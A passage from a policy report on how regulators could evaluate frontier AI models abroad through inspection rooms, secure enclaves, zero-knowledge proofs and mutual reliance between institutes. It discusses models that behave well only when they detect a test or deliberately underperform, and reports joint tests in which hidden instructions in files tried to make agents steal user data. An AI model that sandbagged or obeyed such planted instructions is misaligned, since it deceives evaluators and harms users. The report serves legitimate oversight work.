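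The US Commerce Department nevertheless banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States in June 2024, mainly because the Russian government could compel the company to misuse the software's deep access to customers' computers. Antivirus programs update themselves constantly, so a harmful instruction could arrive the day after a perfect inspection. AI developers also change their products between major releases, for example by adjusting the classifiers that block dangerous requests. An inspection report on a model should therefore state exactly which version and which safeguards the evaluator tested.

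### When Russia read American code

Inspection can also alarm the home state, even if no code leaves the room. Reuters reported in June 2017 that Russia was requiring Western companies, including Cisco, IBM and SAP, to submit the source code of security products for review before selling the products there. Russian intelligence and defence agencies ran the reviews or gave the work to approved contractors. The American company Symantec had stopped taking part because it thought one of the testing laboratories was too close to the Russian government.

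That October, Reuters found that a Russian contractor had reviewed ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its own networks. The seller, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said the review had taken place under close supervision at its research centre outside Russia, and that no code had left the building. Reuters did not find that anyone had used a review to carry out an attack. But supervision cannot stop a skilled reviewer from remembering a weakness in the code.

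Congress responded in section 1655 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018. A company that sells information technology to the Pentagon must disclose whether it has let any foreign government review code it developed specially for the Pentagon. It must also disclose reviews of its ordinary products by governments that the Pentagon lists as cyber threats, and any obligation to allow a foreign review as a condition of a sale. The Pentagon can then impose conditions to reduce the risk. It did not propose detailed contracting rules until November 2024.

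Congress chose disclosure over a ban, so the law would not by itself stop an American AI developer from admitting European inspectors. It might make the developer more reluctant, because a company with a special model for the armed forces would have to report a European review of that model's code, which might prompt questions from its largest customer. It is unclear whether "code" includes weights, for much the same reasons as in the trade treaties.

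### A rule for hiding things honestly

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, has a more developed method for protecting secrets during an inspection. If one member suspects another of hiding chemical weapons, it can request a challenge inspection at almost any site. The host may use "managed access" to protect military and commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a random sample of buildings, which they choose. It can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned substances are present.

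If the host keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to show them by other means that the thing is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, a factory that will not open a tank might let inspectors weigh it or sample the air around it.

No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the method has been practiced but not truly tested between hostile states. The managed access rule is still a good one for AI. Suppose an inspector suspects that a developer trained its model to behave well when it detects a test, and the developer refuses to open its training data. Under the rule, the developer could keep the data closed but would have to offer another way to answer the question. It might search the data for the inspector's terms and report the number of matches, or let the inspector test versions of the model saved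 earlier in training.

### What an evaluator could do in the room

An inspection room would contain computers that hold the model's weights and have no internet connection. The evaluator could load test questions, switch off the safeguards, read the activations, train probes to detect deception, and fine-tune a copy that the developer later deletes. The evaluator would take only written findings and approved data out of the room.

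Hurel and colleagues base their security measures for outside evaluation on established principles that are well suited to an inspection room on the developer's premises. These principles are that evaluators get only the access their task requires and lose it on a fixed date, and that everyone plans for the possibility that an attacker is already inside. The taskforce assigns each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both.

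Matching the inspected model to the one customers use should be easier than it was for Huawei's software. A model's weights are stored in files, and a standard calculation turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if any number in it changes. The evaluator can take the fingerprint during the inspection and ask the developer to run the same calculation on its commercial servers. Somebody still has to confirm that those servers use the files. This can be done with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running.

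Checking where the weights came from is much harder. Banbury could aim to rebuild Huawei's software from source, but an evaluator cannot retrain a frontier model to confirm the developer's account of its training. Retraining would cost far too much, and small differences in how chips carry out the calculations would probably produce different weights anyway.

A visitor can also see how the company made its decisions. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success at the task, assuming the model could have done it. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but other choices may never appear in a public document. An inspector on site can ask the people who made them why. Martino Lena warns that access is only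 a first step, because extra experts still judge a model against standards that the developer sets.

#### Short visits

The most obvious weakness of testing on the developer's premises is limited time. In-depth tests take weeks, and few institutes can send their best people abroad for that long for every new model. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention last at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more, which may be long enough to look for a banned chemical but would hardly be enough to set up a serious fine-tuning experiment.

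A permanent office would help inspectors. Huawei's centre could follow the same products for years because its staff never had to leave, and they knew the code well enough to notice when Huawei broke a promise.

#### Borrowed computers

The evaluator would also depend on the developer for computing power. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, so just holding it would require ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. Full fine-tuning takes several times as much memory, and tests of AI agents may require thousands of long runs. An inspector could not carry that much equipment to the site, so a developer could slow an unwelcome inspection by saying that its chips were busy.

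Evaluators can bring their own software, but if it runs on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to copy the test questions, including any that a government institute keeps secret. One solution is for the evaluator to own the computers while the developer controls the building. Neither side could then copy the other's secrets without breaking a seal or getting past a guard, but the evaluator would have to buy very expensive machines.

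#### Someone else's building

Independent evaluators need to repeat their tests and publish the results, and both are difficult when they have to work on the developer's premises. An evaluator who notices a strange result after flying home has to ask for another visit. The developer also reviews evaluators' notes before the notes can leave the site.

Some review is reasonable, since the notes could contain trade secrets or instructions for making a toxin. The two sides should agree beforehand on what the developer may remove, and the evaluator should be able to say publicly that the developer removed something. Otherwise a developer could delete an embarrassing finding and call it a trade secret.

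### American law follows the visitor

American export controls can apply even if the weights stay in a locked room and never leave the country. Under the deemed export rule, a European official who receives information in a San Francisco office may need the same licence as one who receives it in Brussels.

Setting up the room so that a visiting evaluator cannot see the weights can help a little. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an inspection releases technology only if it actually reveals technology or source code to the visitor. An evaluator who types questions and reads answers has not seen the weights, even if they are on a machine in the next room. The developer's American employees could run deeper tests and pass on only the scores. But the answers may also need a licence, and a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would stop a foreign inspector from using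 the model at all.

The Commission could reduce the export-control problem by sending American experts. Its implementing regulation does not restrict experts by nationality, and showing technology to an American citizen is not normally an export. However, the expert would need a licence to pass controlled technology on to Brussels, and the Commerce Department might argue that anyone working for the Commission receives information on the Commission's behalf. A report that a model is dangerous would be easier to send if it left out technical details. It would be unwise to rely on an American expert without asking the department first.

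On-site inspection is more useful under China's proposed controls, which mainly concern technology that leaves the country. In Case 3, an evaluator could examine the weights at the developer's offices in China and take home only results that reveal no restricted technology. Chinese secrecy and counterespionage laws would still apply to the visitor, and a foreign government's tester who asked probing questions about a sensitive model would be taking a personal risk. The evaluator should therefore get written approval from the authorities as well as an invitation from the company.

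### Hungary's plan for resident inspectors

In October 2026, the Hungarian government proposed a more ambitious kind of on-premises inspection in an informal discussion paper. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, the paper suggested a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would join developers during development and testing, assess the risks, and step in if necessary. The team could slow or stop the development of a model it considered too risky.

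The plan would address a gap in oversight. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model before it goes on the market, and a team present during development would not have to wait for a release or an incident report. It could also watch long experiments that a visiting inspector would miss.

The power to stop development is much harder to exercise abroad than the power to observe it. The EU could impose such a team on a developer working in Europe, such as Mistral, if it passed the necessary law. In California, the team would be exercising European authority on American territory, which requires American consent. The EU could make admitting the team a condition of selling models in Europe, but that threat would have the same weaknesses as a threat to ban a model because its developer withheld the weights.

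Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU telecoms ministers in Brussels on 1 December. Bede reports that he thinks companies' voluntary promises are not enough and governments have to take up these initiatives. Tanács also pointed to similar proposals by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants independent outside experts involved in development and testing. Martino Lena notes that Amodei committed his company to such evaluators a few days after it had kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI. A promise that depends on the continued willingness of the company or the US government is a poor substitute for a right of entry.

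In their reported remarks, other ministers supported international cooperation but did not take up Hungary's plan. *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ*, by the Belarusian news site Charter 97 (2026), summarises Politico's account of the meeting. France's digital minister wanted Europe to be more active in writing international rules, and Estonia's thought that AI propaganda and autonomous weapons called for a global response. Poland's representative said legislation alone would not be enough and asked for more investment and automatic defences against cyberattacks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, stressed cybersecurity and coordination between governments and business.

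Support for outside verification extends beyond the ministers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those statements, including figures on computing power and test results. Resident inspectors could do that, but so could experts who visited regularly, and neither would need the power to halt a company's work.

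### A room for the AI Office

In Case 1, the American developer could respond to the AI Office's order for its weights by offering to let the Office inspect them in a room in California. The Commission's regulation does not require a copy, so the Office could accept the offer without giving up its legal position.

The developer would still need a licence if the inspectors would see controlled technology. But it would be asking the Commerce Department for much less, because it could name the inspectors, limit the visit to a few weeks and promise that the weights would stay in the United States. An official who would never approve sending a copy of the weights to Brussels might approve that. The American government would also have to consent to Commission officials investigating on its territory, which it could do in the same negotiation.

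Some evidence suggests that patient negotiation can work. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had obtained the access that the American directive had interrupted in June. But a company may release its next model during a three-month delay, so the developer and the Office should agree on the terms of a visit before they need one.

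The licence conditions could cause a second dispute. Washington might insist on recording everything the inspectors did, or exclude inspectors of certain nationalities, and the Commission has grounds to resist both under its regulation. The Commission could accept these conditions if the investigation allowed it, for instance by letting the developer keep encrypted logs that could be opened only with the Office's agreement or if there was evidence of theft.

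Sending six people to California for a month would also take a sixth of the Office's evaluation unit away from work on every other model on the European market, though outside experts could fill some of the places. For most questions about dangerous capabilities, the Office would do better to test through an API from Brussels and reserve on-site inspection for work that needs the weights, such as looking for signs that the model hides what it can do.

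If the Commerce Department refuses even a supervised visit, the European inspectors cannot use the room. The developer could then ask American evaluators to do the work there and send the Office whatever conclusions the law allows, but the Office would be relying on an inspection it had not carried out.

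## Technical methods for evaluating without disclosure

Cryptography and specialised chips may let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, and without letting the developer see the test. A sealed computer or a mathematical proof protects the secrets, so the two sides can stay in different countries. An inspection room also protects the weights, but the evaluator has to travel there and work under the host's supervision.

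### Two sets of secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a privacy problem as one side needing information that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when this happens in both directions. For example, an evaluator may need a model's activations, which the developer guards because they could help someone reconstruct the model. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to prevent misuse of the access, but would then learn the test questions.

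Evaluators have good reason to fear that models will be trained on their questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to record an evaluator's queries, but the evaluator cannot check whether the promise is kept. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully secret set away from the company's servers.

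Secrecy also has drawbacks for the evaluator. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known how they planned to work. When both sides withhold information, each has less reason to trust the result, because the evaluator cannot tell which model answered and the developer cannot tell whether the grading was fair.

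### How an enclave test runs

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding its contents from the machine's operator. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for its genuine chips, so anyone can check a signature. The chip creates a second, new key each time the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory.

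Trask and colleagues describe a test that uses PySyft, a program made by the nonprofit OpenMined. It runs as follows:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code that analyses the answers.
2. One side rents a server with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
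3. Each side asks for an attestation, a signed list of fingerprints of the software in the enclave. It compares these with the fingerprints it expects and includes a random number in its request, so that nobody can send it an old attestation.
4. Each side sends its files through an encrypted connection that only this enclave can open.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only commands from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
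6. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed on, and shuts down.

Attestation shows that the software has not changed, but an evaluator also needs to know what the software does. Ideally, the builds are reproducible, meaning that anyone can rebuild the software from published code and get the same fingerprint. The basic problem at Banbury was that Huawei did not achieve reproducible builds.

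### What the enclave pilots showed

In 2024 OpenMined tried the method with staff from Britain's AISI and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years earlier, and five rows of public biology questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not achieve the main goal, because neither side had any secrets to protect.

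The 2026 pilots used real confidential material. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed commercial model that fitted on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test of harmful content specific to Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts.

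The second of those assurances depended partly on Google. Google owned the model and the cloud servers, and its service signed and checked the attestations. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the model's code used proprietary components that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. These were reasonable compromises between willing partners, but a regulator investigating a company it distrusts should insist on a different cloud provider and an independent check of the attestation.

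Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a compressed eight-billion-parameter Llama model in an Amazon enclave without a graphics chip. It cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary inference on a graphics chip and produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5% on graphics chips with built-in enclaves, although that figure comes from Nvidia, not their pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after tuning, protected inference on newer chips runs almost as fast as unprotected inference.

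Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had become the main source of delay. Frontier models will need many linked enclaves instead of one, which the pilots did not test.

### Proving a score for a hidden model

Evaluators can use cryptography to check a result without trusting any chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, a short string of numbers that binds the developer to specific weights without revealing them. It then runs the evaluator's test and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the result. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

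As a toy example, suppose a model has two secret weights, 3 and 4. Each question is a pair of numbers, and the model answers by multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 4, then adding the results.

1. The developer picks two random numbers, 5 and 7, to disguise the weights. For the first weight, it calculates 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 12. For the second, it calculates 2⁴ × 3⁷ = 34,992, and the remainder is 9. It publishes 12 and 9 as its commitments.
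2. The evaluator sends two questions, (1, 1) and (1, 0). The model answers 7 and 3, for a total score of 10.
3. The developer reports the score and a check number. To get the check number, it puts the same questions to its random numbers in place of the weights: (5 + 7) + 5 = 17.
4. The questions use the first weight twice and the second once, so the evaluator calculates 12 × 12 × 9 = 1,296. Divided by 23, this leaves 8. The evaluator then calculates 2¹⁰ × 3¹⁷ from the reported score and check number, which also leaves 8.

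The match confirms the score. The evaluator still does not know the weights or the separate answers, since weights of 2 and 6 would also have given a total of 10. With numbers this small, the developer could find a check number for a false score by trial and error, so real systems use numbers too large for that to be practical. They also need other kinds of checks, because a language model does much more than add and multiply by known numbers.

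The protocol in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) requires the developer to commit to a language model before the auditor chooses the test. If the developer saw the questions first, it could train a model to do well on them and commit to that one.

### What the proofs cost

Researchers can now produce such proofs for large models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single graphics chip. Proofs generally took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, a test with 1,000 questions of this length would take about 26 hours and cost $64.

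However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Nineteen tests of 1,000 questions would produce that many proofs, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the model's weights. It has produced proofs for outputs from a 400-billion-parameter Llama model, although only about 16 billion parameters are active for each token. It handles sequences of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof covers only the next token.

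Both systems prove the output of a modified model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary AI chips round their calculations in ways that are hard to prove exactly. The modified 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Modifying two newer Qwen models lowered their total scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic by less than two percentage points. A proven score is therefore fairly good evidence of average ability, but weaker evidence of how the commercial model would answer a particular dangerous question.

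Zero-knowledge proofs usually protect only the developer. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two earlier proposals for auditing with such proofs assumed the developer could see the whole audit. An evaluator using these proofs should write new questions for each test and expect the developer to see them.

### Is it the model that customers use?

An enclave or a proof can show that a particular set of weights produced a score, but customers may be using different weights. The developer has a motive to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. Volkswagen similarly programmed cars to reduce emissions only when they detected an official test.

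The simplest remedy is to give each version an identifier that reveals nothing about it, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Someone still has to check that the product matches its identifier. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the commercial service, like the audit, in enclaves. The audit enclave would publish a fingerprint of the model alongside its score. When a customer asked a question, the service's enclave would check its weights against that fingerprint and sign a statement linking the model, the score, the question and the answer.

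A check that takes less computation compares traces of the model's calculations. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) compresses a model's intermediate values into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Someone who holds the weights can repeat the calculation and see whether the traces match. A foreign evaluator usually doesn't hold the weights, so it would need help from someone who does.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes that developers publish a commitment to everything that shapes an answer, including number formats, hidden instructions and the rules for choosing words. The developer would then prove random samples of the computation behind each response. This works with the model as customers use it, without converting it to whole numbers. But the default settings tolerate errors in just under half the computation or half the generated words, because Song designed them to catch companies that save money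 by substituting a cheaper model. They would not reliably catch a developer that altered a few dangerous answers. Stricter settings are possible but require more samples, and the proving work grows roughly in proportion.

### What a correct score leaves out

Enclaves and proofs work best for a fixed test, but red-teamers adapt each attack to the model's previous answers. The two sides could approve a program that allows open conversation inside the enclave, but the developer would then be unable to see what an outside tester was doing with its model. Users may also be able to extract a model through their prompts even when an enclave protects the weights, according to Schnabl and colleagues.

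Tests of a model's internals should be easier to accommodate. Tlaie and Farrell describe steering vectors, which push a model's activations in a chosen direction, such as towards caution, so that evaluators can measure how its answers change. An enclave could run such a test and release only the measurement. The 2026 pilots used only prompts and answers, so this remains a proposal. An earlier design for remote analysis required the developer to read all the evaluator's code, which would have exposed the evaluator's methods. PySyft's blacked-out code is meant to prevent that exposure.

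None of these methods can detect whether a model is underperforming on purpose. If it recognises a test and deliberately answers badly, the enclave will record the bad answers and a proof will certify them. Hiding the questions from the developer does not prevent this, because the model still has to read them. Fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities, and an enclave could in principle run it, but producing a proof of the fine-tuning is much harder. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

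### Whose chip is it?

The best-known enclave chips come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. An enclave's protection depends on the chip's manufacturer keeping the keys secret and refusing to help either side cheat. A Chinese developer might reasonably doubt that an American company would refuse its own government, and a European evaluator might have the same doubt about a Chinese chipmaker.

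Attackers can also attack the hardware directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries might evaluate each other's models in enclaves and warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers would make the score more trustworthy, because an attacker would have to fake the results from all of them. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, it would also make the secrets less safe, because one compromised chip could leak everything.

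The enclave's location determines who has to trust it. If it is in the developer's own data centre, the weights never leave the developer's control, and the chip mainly protects the evaluator's questions and the accuracy of the result. If it is in the evaluator's country, the secrecy of the weights depends on a chip that a foreign government can seize and take apart. Home states will find the first arrangement much easier to accept.

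### Is a score an export?

A model's score on a virology test, such as 73 of 100 questions correct, would not help anyone grow a virus, so sharing it should not need an American export licence, but sharing the model's answers might. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff received the model's full answers and graded them, and a foreign evaluator that did the same could receive controlled information. A grading program inside the enclave would avoid this, but the evaluator's staff could then not read the answers and notice mistakes or anything unexpected.

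Remote access to the enclave might still count as an export, because the Commerce Department has not settled the question. A zero-knowledge proof is safer because the developer's American staff can run the model, so no foreigner needs to use it. But the proof must hide the weights. A system like Sable would release a closed model bit by bit, which officials could fairly call an export.

A developer might instead send encrypted weights to an enclave abroad. Section 734.18 of the Export Administration Regulations exempts sending and storing unclassified technology or software if it is protected by strong enough end-to-end encryption. The data must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. The sender also may not deliberately store it in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Handing over a decryption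 key can require the same licence as handing over the technology.

This exemption fits cloud storage better than an AI test. An enclave has to decrypt the weights inside the chip to run the model. The developer could argue that it is both sender and recipient, since nobody else can read what the enclave holds. The department could reply that the exemption covers sending and storing, but this model would be running in London for a foreign government. Both readings are plausible, so the developer should get a written opinion first. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. An accepted standard would give export officials something definite to write into a licence.

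China's draft controls apply when restricted technology leaves the country. Remote testing in an enclave in China resembles API use, which the controls do not cover. Putting a copy of the weights on a server abroad would probably fall under the controls even if the copy were encrypted.

| Arrangement | American rules | Chinese rules, if the draft takes effect unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave in the home state, only scores leave | Probably no licence, unless officials treat the connection as an export | Apparently outside the export controls |
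| Enclave in the home state, full answers leave | Some answers may need a licence | Apparently outside the export controls, but secrecy law may apply |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | Probably no licence | Apparently outside the export controls |
| Encrypted weights in an enclave abroad | Arguably exempt | A licence, or a ban if core data is involved |

A blocking statute can apply even when a developer shares only an evaluation score. Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, for example, a Chinese developer might need approval to send a score to the EU's AI Office.

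The AI Office does not have to accept test scores alone, and a developer that offers only a sealed test has not complied with an order for the weights. The offer could still help the developer, because a demand for a copy is harder to justify if the Office can answer its question by testing in an enclave. An enclave could also keep the developer from logging the Commission's tests, as the Commission demands, so the Commission would not have to rely on the developer's assurance.

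### A sealed test in China

In Case 3, the evaluator should ask for an enclave in the developer's Chinese data centre. The weights would stay in the country, and the developer would not have to trust a foreign chip to keep them secret. If the developer trained the model on core data, no licence could allow the weights to leave, so an enclave may be the only way to run deep tests. The developer should still ask the ministry to confirm that remote work in an enclave counts as a service, especially if the tests use activations.

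The evaluator would have to trust the chip in a building that the developer controls and the Chinese government can enter. The evaluator could insist on a manufacturer it trusts and check the attestation itself, but if Scher and Thiergart are right, neither step would stop a determined state. AISI should therefore not send questions that would reveal what Britain knows about weapons.

The model may also be too large for existing tools. The model in the 2026 pilots fit on one chip, but a model with two trillion parameters would not. It would also be about five times the size of the Llama model in Anthropic's proofs. For now, the evaluator could do most of its work through an ordinary API with the safeguards removed. It could then ask for a short enclave test on a smaller version of the model, to find out whether the arrangement works before relying on it for the full model.

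## Relying on another country's evaluation

A government that cannot test a foreign model can use results from an evaluator that can, most obviously a public institute in the developer's own country. The weights then stay in that country, and no foreign evaluator needs access to the model. But the government has to trust a report about a model it has not examined.

### Who tests and who decides

Reliance means one authority accepts another's evaluation in place of its own. Under mutual recognition, two authorities must accept each other's evaluations. In joint testing, several authorities plan an evaluation together and divide the work.

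| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who is responsible for acting on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The home state's institute | The relying state |
| Mutual recognition | Each state's institute, for models built there | The relying state, which needs a reason to reject the other's findings |
| Joint testing | Whichever institutes the group chooses | Each state for itself |

If Britain accepted an American report that a model could not help anyone build a weapon, and the report was wrong, British ministers would still have to answer for it at home.

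### Sharing inspections of medicine factories

Medicine factories must follow rules on matters such as raw materials, equipment and testing, and government inspectors visit to check that they do. A factory in Ireland that sold to both Europe and America could expect inspectors from both. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections, but they never fully carried out the agreement, according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) from EMA, the EU's medicines agency. The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) replaced the relevant part of the agreement.

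Each side had to assess the other first. The EU had a single authority to judge, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and approved it in June 2017. The FDA had to judge 28 national inspectorates. Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, and an FDA statement carried by American Pharmaceutical Review describe what it did:

1. From 2014, FDA experts went to Europe to watch EU officials audit each inspectorate.
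2. They also watched each inspectorate inspect a factory.
3. The FDA agreed confidentiality terms with each inspectorate, so that the two could exchange reports containing company secrets, and checked its rules on conflicts of interest.
4. It then decided whether the inspectorate was "capable", which did not require procedures identical to its own.

The FDA approved the first eight inspectorates in November 2017 and the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019. According to EMA, the FDA had never before recognised another country's inspectorate.

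An inspectorate now has 30 days to send a report when the other side asks for one. The other side can reject a report with serious inconsistencies, ask for a new inspection, or suspend its recognition of the inspectorate. It can still send its own inspectors, though this is an exception under the agreement.

The agreement defines accepting a document as relying on its "factual findings". The FDA might accept an Irish inspector's finding that a factory's air filters had failed, for example, but it would decide for itself whether Americans could safely take the factory's pills.

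By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU because it could use European reports instead. The FDA estimated that it cut routine inspections there by 25% that year, according to *MRA*, a notice on a website for drug manufacturers. In the 2024 financial year, a record 198 inspections took place under the FDA's agreement with the EU and similar ones with Britain and Switzerland, according to GMP Publishing. The FDA's own inspectors carried out 972.

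Those figures measure saved work. Abdoo, an FDA official, reports that a committee of the US National Academies studied such agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on how well they worked.

Five years of preparation would be far too long for testing a single AI model, but the FDA was assessing inspectorates. Once it had approved one, it could use that inspectorate's reports on any factory the agreement covered. A government that approved a foreign AI institute could likewise use the institute's reports on each new model.

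### Trusting a foreign regulator with audit papers

The EU's audit rules deal with the earlier question of whether to let a foreign regulator see confidential papers at all. Here the EU is in the position of the home state, and its audit firms may not give their working papers to a foreign regulator on their own initiative. A member state may allow the transfer only if the European Commission has declared the foreign regulator "adequate" and the two countries' regulators have a reciprocal agreement. Transfers of personal data must also comply with EU privacy law.

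The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 September 2010* (2010) approved the two American regulators, the PCAOB and the SEC. The Commission looked at their powers, secrecy rules and ability to share documents in return. American law barred the PCAOB from sending documents to Europe, so the Commission accepted that the SEC would supply them on request instead.

Even with approval, the Americans can obtain papers only through the national regulator or with its consent, and that regulator normally leads any joint inspection in its country.

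An adequacy decision also does not mean that either side accepts the other's inspections. The Commission decides separately whether the foreign system is "equivalent", and if it is, member states can reduce their own supervision of that country's auditors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 11 June 2013* (2013) found the American system equivalent, but noted that the Americans wanted to study the European systems further before relying on them, as they had also said in 2010.

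Progress since then has been slow. By 2022, when the European Commission issued *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1297*, the PCAOB was relying to some extent on inspections by several European regulators, and inspectors from the two sides sometimes divided up a file. This must have saved some work, although the decision gives no figure. The two sides had still not reached full reliance, the stated goal since 2010, so the Commission limited its approval to July 2028.

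The European Commission can also approve a regulator it has little experience with. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1874* (2019), it declared China's audit authorities adequate for five years while admitting a "lack of practical experience" in working with them. China was still refusing American inspections at the time. Britain's audit regulator had worked under EU rules until Brexit, but the Commission approved it only in October 2025, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1992* (2025).

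Joint inspections led by the home regulator could be useful for AI. American officials could run a new model while AISI's staff chose some of the tests and watched the results. The United States would keep control of the model, and AISI would learn more than it could from a finished report. AISI's staff might still need an export licence for what they saw.

### What AI institutes have tested together

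The international network of AI institutes has ten members, including the EU's AI Office and institutes from Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. China is not a member. The network has published three joint exercises:

- **November 2024:** the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot.
- **February 2025:** the main strand tested safeguards in ten languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as its leaders.
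- **July 2025:** nine members tested AI agents, without the United States.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the third joint testing exercise. Singapore led one part, in which two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud. Others were harmless, but a file or website contained hidden instructions to steal the user's data or money.

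Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes mostly translated the tasks and judged what the models had done. The larger, closed-weight model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model in about 23%.

The institutes also had two other models judge the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, has no institute in the network. A country that relies on foreign evaluations may therefore get the least reliable results in its own languages.

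In the other part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on hacking puzzles. They started from a common set-up, then each varied different settings. The results are better evidence of the effect of those settings than of how far three institutes would disagree if they tested the same model separately.

Even so, the exercise suggests that institutes might disagree because of chance or differences in judgement. In one set of 79 puzzles, there were 45 that a model solved on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. The human judges also did not always agree about what counted as harm. They were unsure, for example, whether an agent should send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A relying state can check a factual finding by repeating the test, but it may need to make such judgements itself.

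In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each ran its own tests, and they published the findings jointly. Because both had access to the models, neither had to rely on the other's evaluation. This arrangement is stronger than reliance, but it requires access that a home state may refuse.

### Different rules ask different questions

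The medicine agreement depends on both sides having detailed rules for factories. Few comparable rules exist for AI. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, and that three-quarters of the binding laws and regulations did not define general-purpose AI.

Even the stricter laws require different things. Schwab's team cites research comparing the AI Act with California's law on frontier models, which requires developers to deal with "catastrophic risk" and report "critical safety incidents". The AI Act has no direct equivalent of either category, so a thorough report written for California could leave some of the AI Office's questions unanswered.

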